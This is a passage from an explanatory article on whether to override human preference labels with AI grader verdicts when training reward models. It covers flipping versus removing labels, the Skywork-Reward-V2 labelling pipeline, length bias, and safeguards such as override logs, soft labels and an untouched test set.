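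Flipping and removal both worked better as the confidence threshold rose, and at high thresholds both significantly beat training on the original labels, by up to 4%. Applying them to random items brought no such gain. Flipping worked better than removal at high confidence but worse on random items.

If a share p of 100 flagged labels is wrong, the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones explains the difference.

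| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | Keep | Remove | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13%, as in a random sample | +74 | 0 | −74 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70%, about the precision above 95% confidence | −40 | 0 | +40 |

Flipping a wrong label keeps information that removing it would discard. If errors are random, flipping is better than removal once more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. The required share is higher if the mistaken flips run in one direction. The paper also attributes the gains partly to the high error rates in these datasets (6% to 21%), so flipping should achieve less on cleaner labels.

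The test may favour the method slightly. Experts had corrected the test labels only where the same ensemble disagreed with the original annotators, so a classifier trained to imitate the ensemble would not be penalised for errors the ensemble shared with those annotators. The task was also classification with mostly objective answers, not preference labelling.

The best evidence on preference data comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, in which Liu and colleagues reversed millions of discarded pairs. Human annotators first built a "gold" set of verified labels over eight rounds. Under a strict protocol, they had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an LLM run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final judgment themselves.

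Language models then labelled a larger "silver" set. To build it, software found the gold pairs on which the current reward model was wrong or unsure, and retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs for each. The language models labelled these after reading similar pairs that people had already labelled. The researchers trained the reward model on the silver labels and used the gold set to choose its best version. In a second stage, software applied what the project had learned to tens of millions of other pairs, with no further human labelling.

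The researchers tested how much the annotators' working method mattered, using the average benchmark score of a reward model trained on the results.

| How people checked the new pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new pairs | 71.0 |
| They saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| They also saw notes, first drafted by an LLM, on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| They followed the full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

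The first gain, 0.4 points, could be noise, since the three batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. Filtering by language models alone gained 0.1 points, so a quick human check was hardly better than an automatic one. Careful human checking was much better. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples also added 0.9 points, which suggests that a grader works best when it extends human judgments to similar cases. Before overriding a label, a team should therefore find out how the annotator made it, because replacing a careful judgment risks losing far more than replacing a ten-second guess.

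Reversing the discarded pairs improved the reward model on all seven benchmarks. Its score rose from 77.3 to 79.8 on a benchmark built from real human preferences, and from 86.5 to 93.5 on the RM-Bench pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. This is good evidence that automatic reversal need not create a bias towards style, at least when human judgments guide the filters that choose the pairs. However, the researchers put the human-labelled public data through the first stage and left the other data for the second, so the experiment provides little evidence about overriding a paid annotator's label.

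Evidence of harm is less direct. Replacing every rating in the LLMJudge test by Yang and colleagues would have increased the number of errors. So would replacing every JudgeBench label that JEV disputed in the adjudication by Li and colleagues. But neither study trained a reward model on wrongly overridden preferences and measured its bias, so the 60% in the length example is a prediction.

### Safeguards

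The easiest safeguard is to never delete the human label. For the lease, the dataset would keep the annotator's choice of A, the annotator's code, the version of the guidelines and whether the annotator had used any tools. Separate columns would record the grader's name and instructions, its verdict of B, its confidence of 0.84, the action taken and the label now in use. If the team later finds a fault in the grader, it can reverse every affected override in minutes, but it would still have to retrain any reward model already trained on those labels.

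A team can also use a log of overrides to find one-sided errors. If 210 of 300 overrides favoured the longer answer, this is very unlikely to be chance, because a balanced grader would nearly always favour it between 133 and 167 times. However, the grader may be right if annotators have been choosing short answers to save time. To check, experts can judge all 90 overrides towards shorter answers and a random 90 of the others, without seeing the grader's verdict or the human label. If they support 90% of the changes towards shorter answers but only 70% of those towards longer ones, the team can keep overriding towards shorter answers and send the other disputes to experts. Adding more graders is a poor substitute for expert rulings, because graders often share errors.

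The team should also count overrides by topic and by group of annotators. Suppose 100 annotators label 1,000 comparisons each, and the grader disputes 5% of the labels from 80 of them and 15% of the labels from the other 20. If software overrides every dispute, a fifth of the annotators account for 3,000 of the 7,000 replaced labels, or 43%. Those 20 annotators may be less careful, but if experts uphold their labels in most disputes, the grader is removing sound judgments that this group makes more often than others. If experts split too, the team should treat the dispute as legitimate disagreement and keep the labels. The team needs larger samples from small groups before drawing any conclusion, and it should get annotators' consent before using their background information.

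*Soft labels* are a compromise between keeping a label and replacing it. Instead of recording that B won, the team records a probability y that people prefer B, and the reward model minimises

−y log σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)) − (1 − y) log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

A value of 0.7 trains the model to favor B modestly, and 0.5 trains it to treat the answers as about equal. Such a label suits the tenants' 70 to 30 split, provided the number comes from people's choices. A grader's confidence in its verdict can't replace those choices, because it may be high even on a question that divides people.

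Soft labels reduce one-sided errors without removing them. The next table returns to the 5,000 correct labels that the length-biased grader disputed.

| Treatment of the 5,000 labels | Length bonus b | Predicted preference for the longer of two equally good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the human label | 0 | 50% |
| Remove the item | 0.06 | 51% |
| Use a soft label of 0.5 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Override | 0.41 | 60% |

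Removal does surprisingly well here. It leaves a small bias because most of the comparisons it deletes would have trained the reward model to score good short answers highly. The example includes only mistaken objections, so it understates how much the stronger treatments help when many objections are right. A team that suspects a length bias but can't afford experts should still prefer removal to overriding.

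Finally, the team needs a test set that no grader has influenced. It should draw the items at random before running any grader, have several people label each one without AI suggestions, and let them record ties. It also shouldn't drop items that graders later dispute, since that would favour the graders, just as changing the labels would. The gold set of Liu and colleagues wouldn't fully qualify, because its annotators could use AI assistants and worked from notes that an LLM had drafted.

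With 1,000 such items, the team can measure a reward model's accuracy to within about two percentage points. It should report accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer is shorter, because an average over all pairs can hide a length bias. Comparing a reward model trained on the original labels with one trained on the overridden labels would show whether the overrides helped. If the second model scores higher overall but lower on pairs in which the better answer is shorter, the grader has corrected real errors but also added its own bias, and the team should restrict overrides to the direction that experts support.
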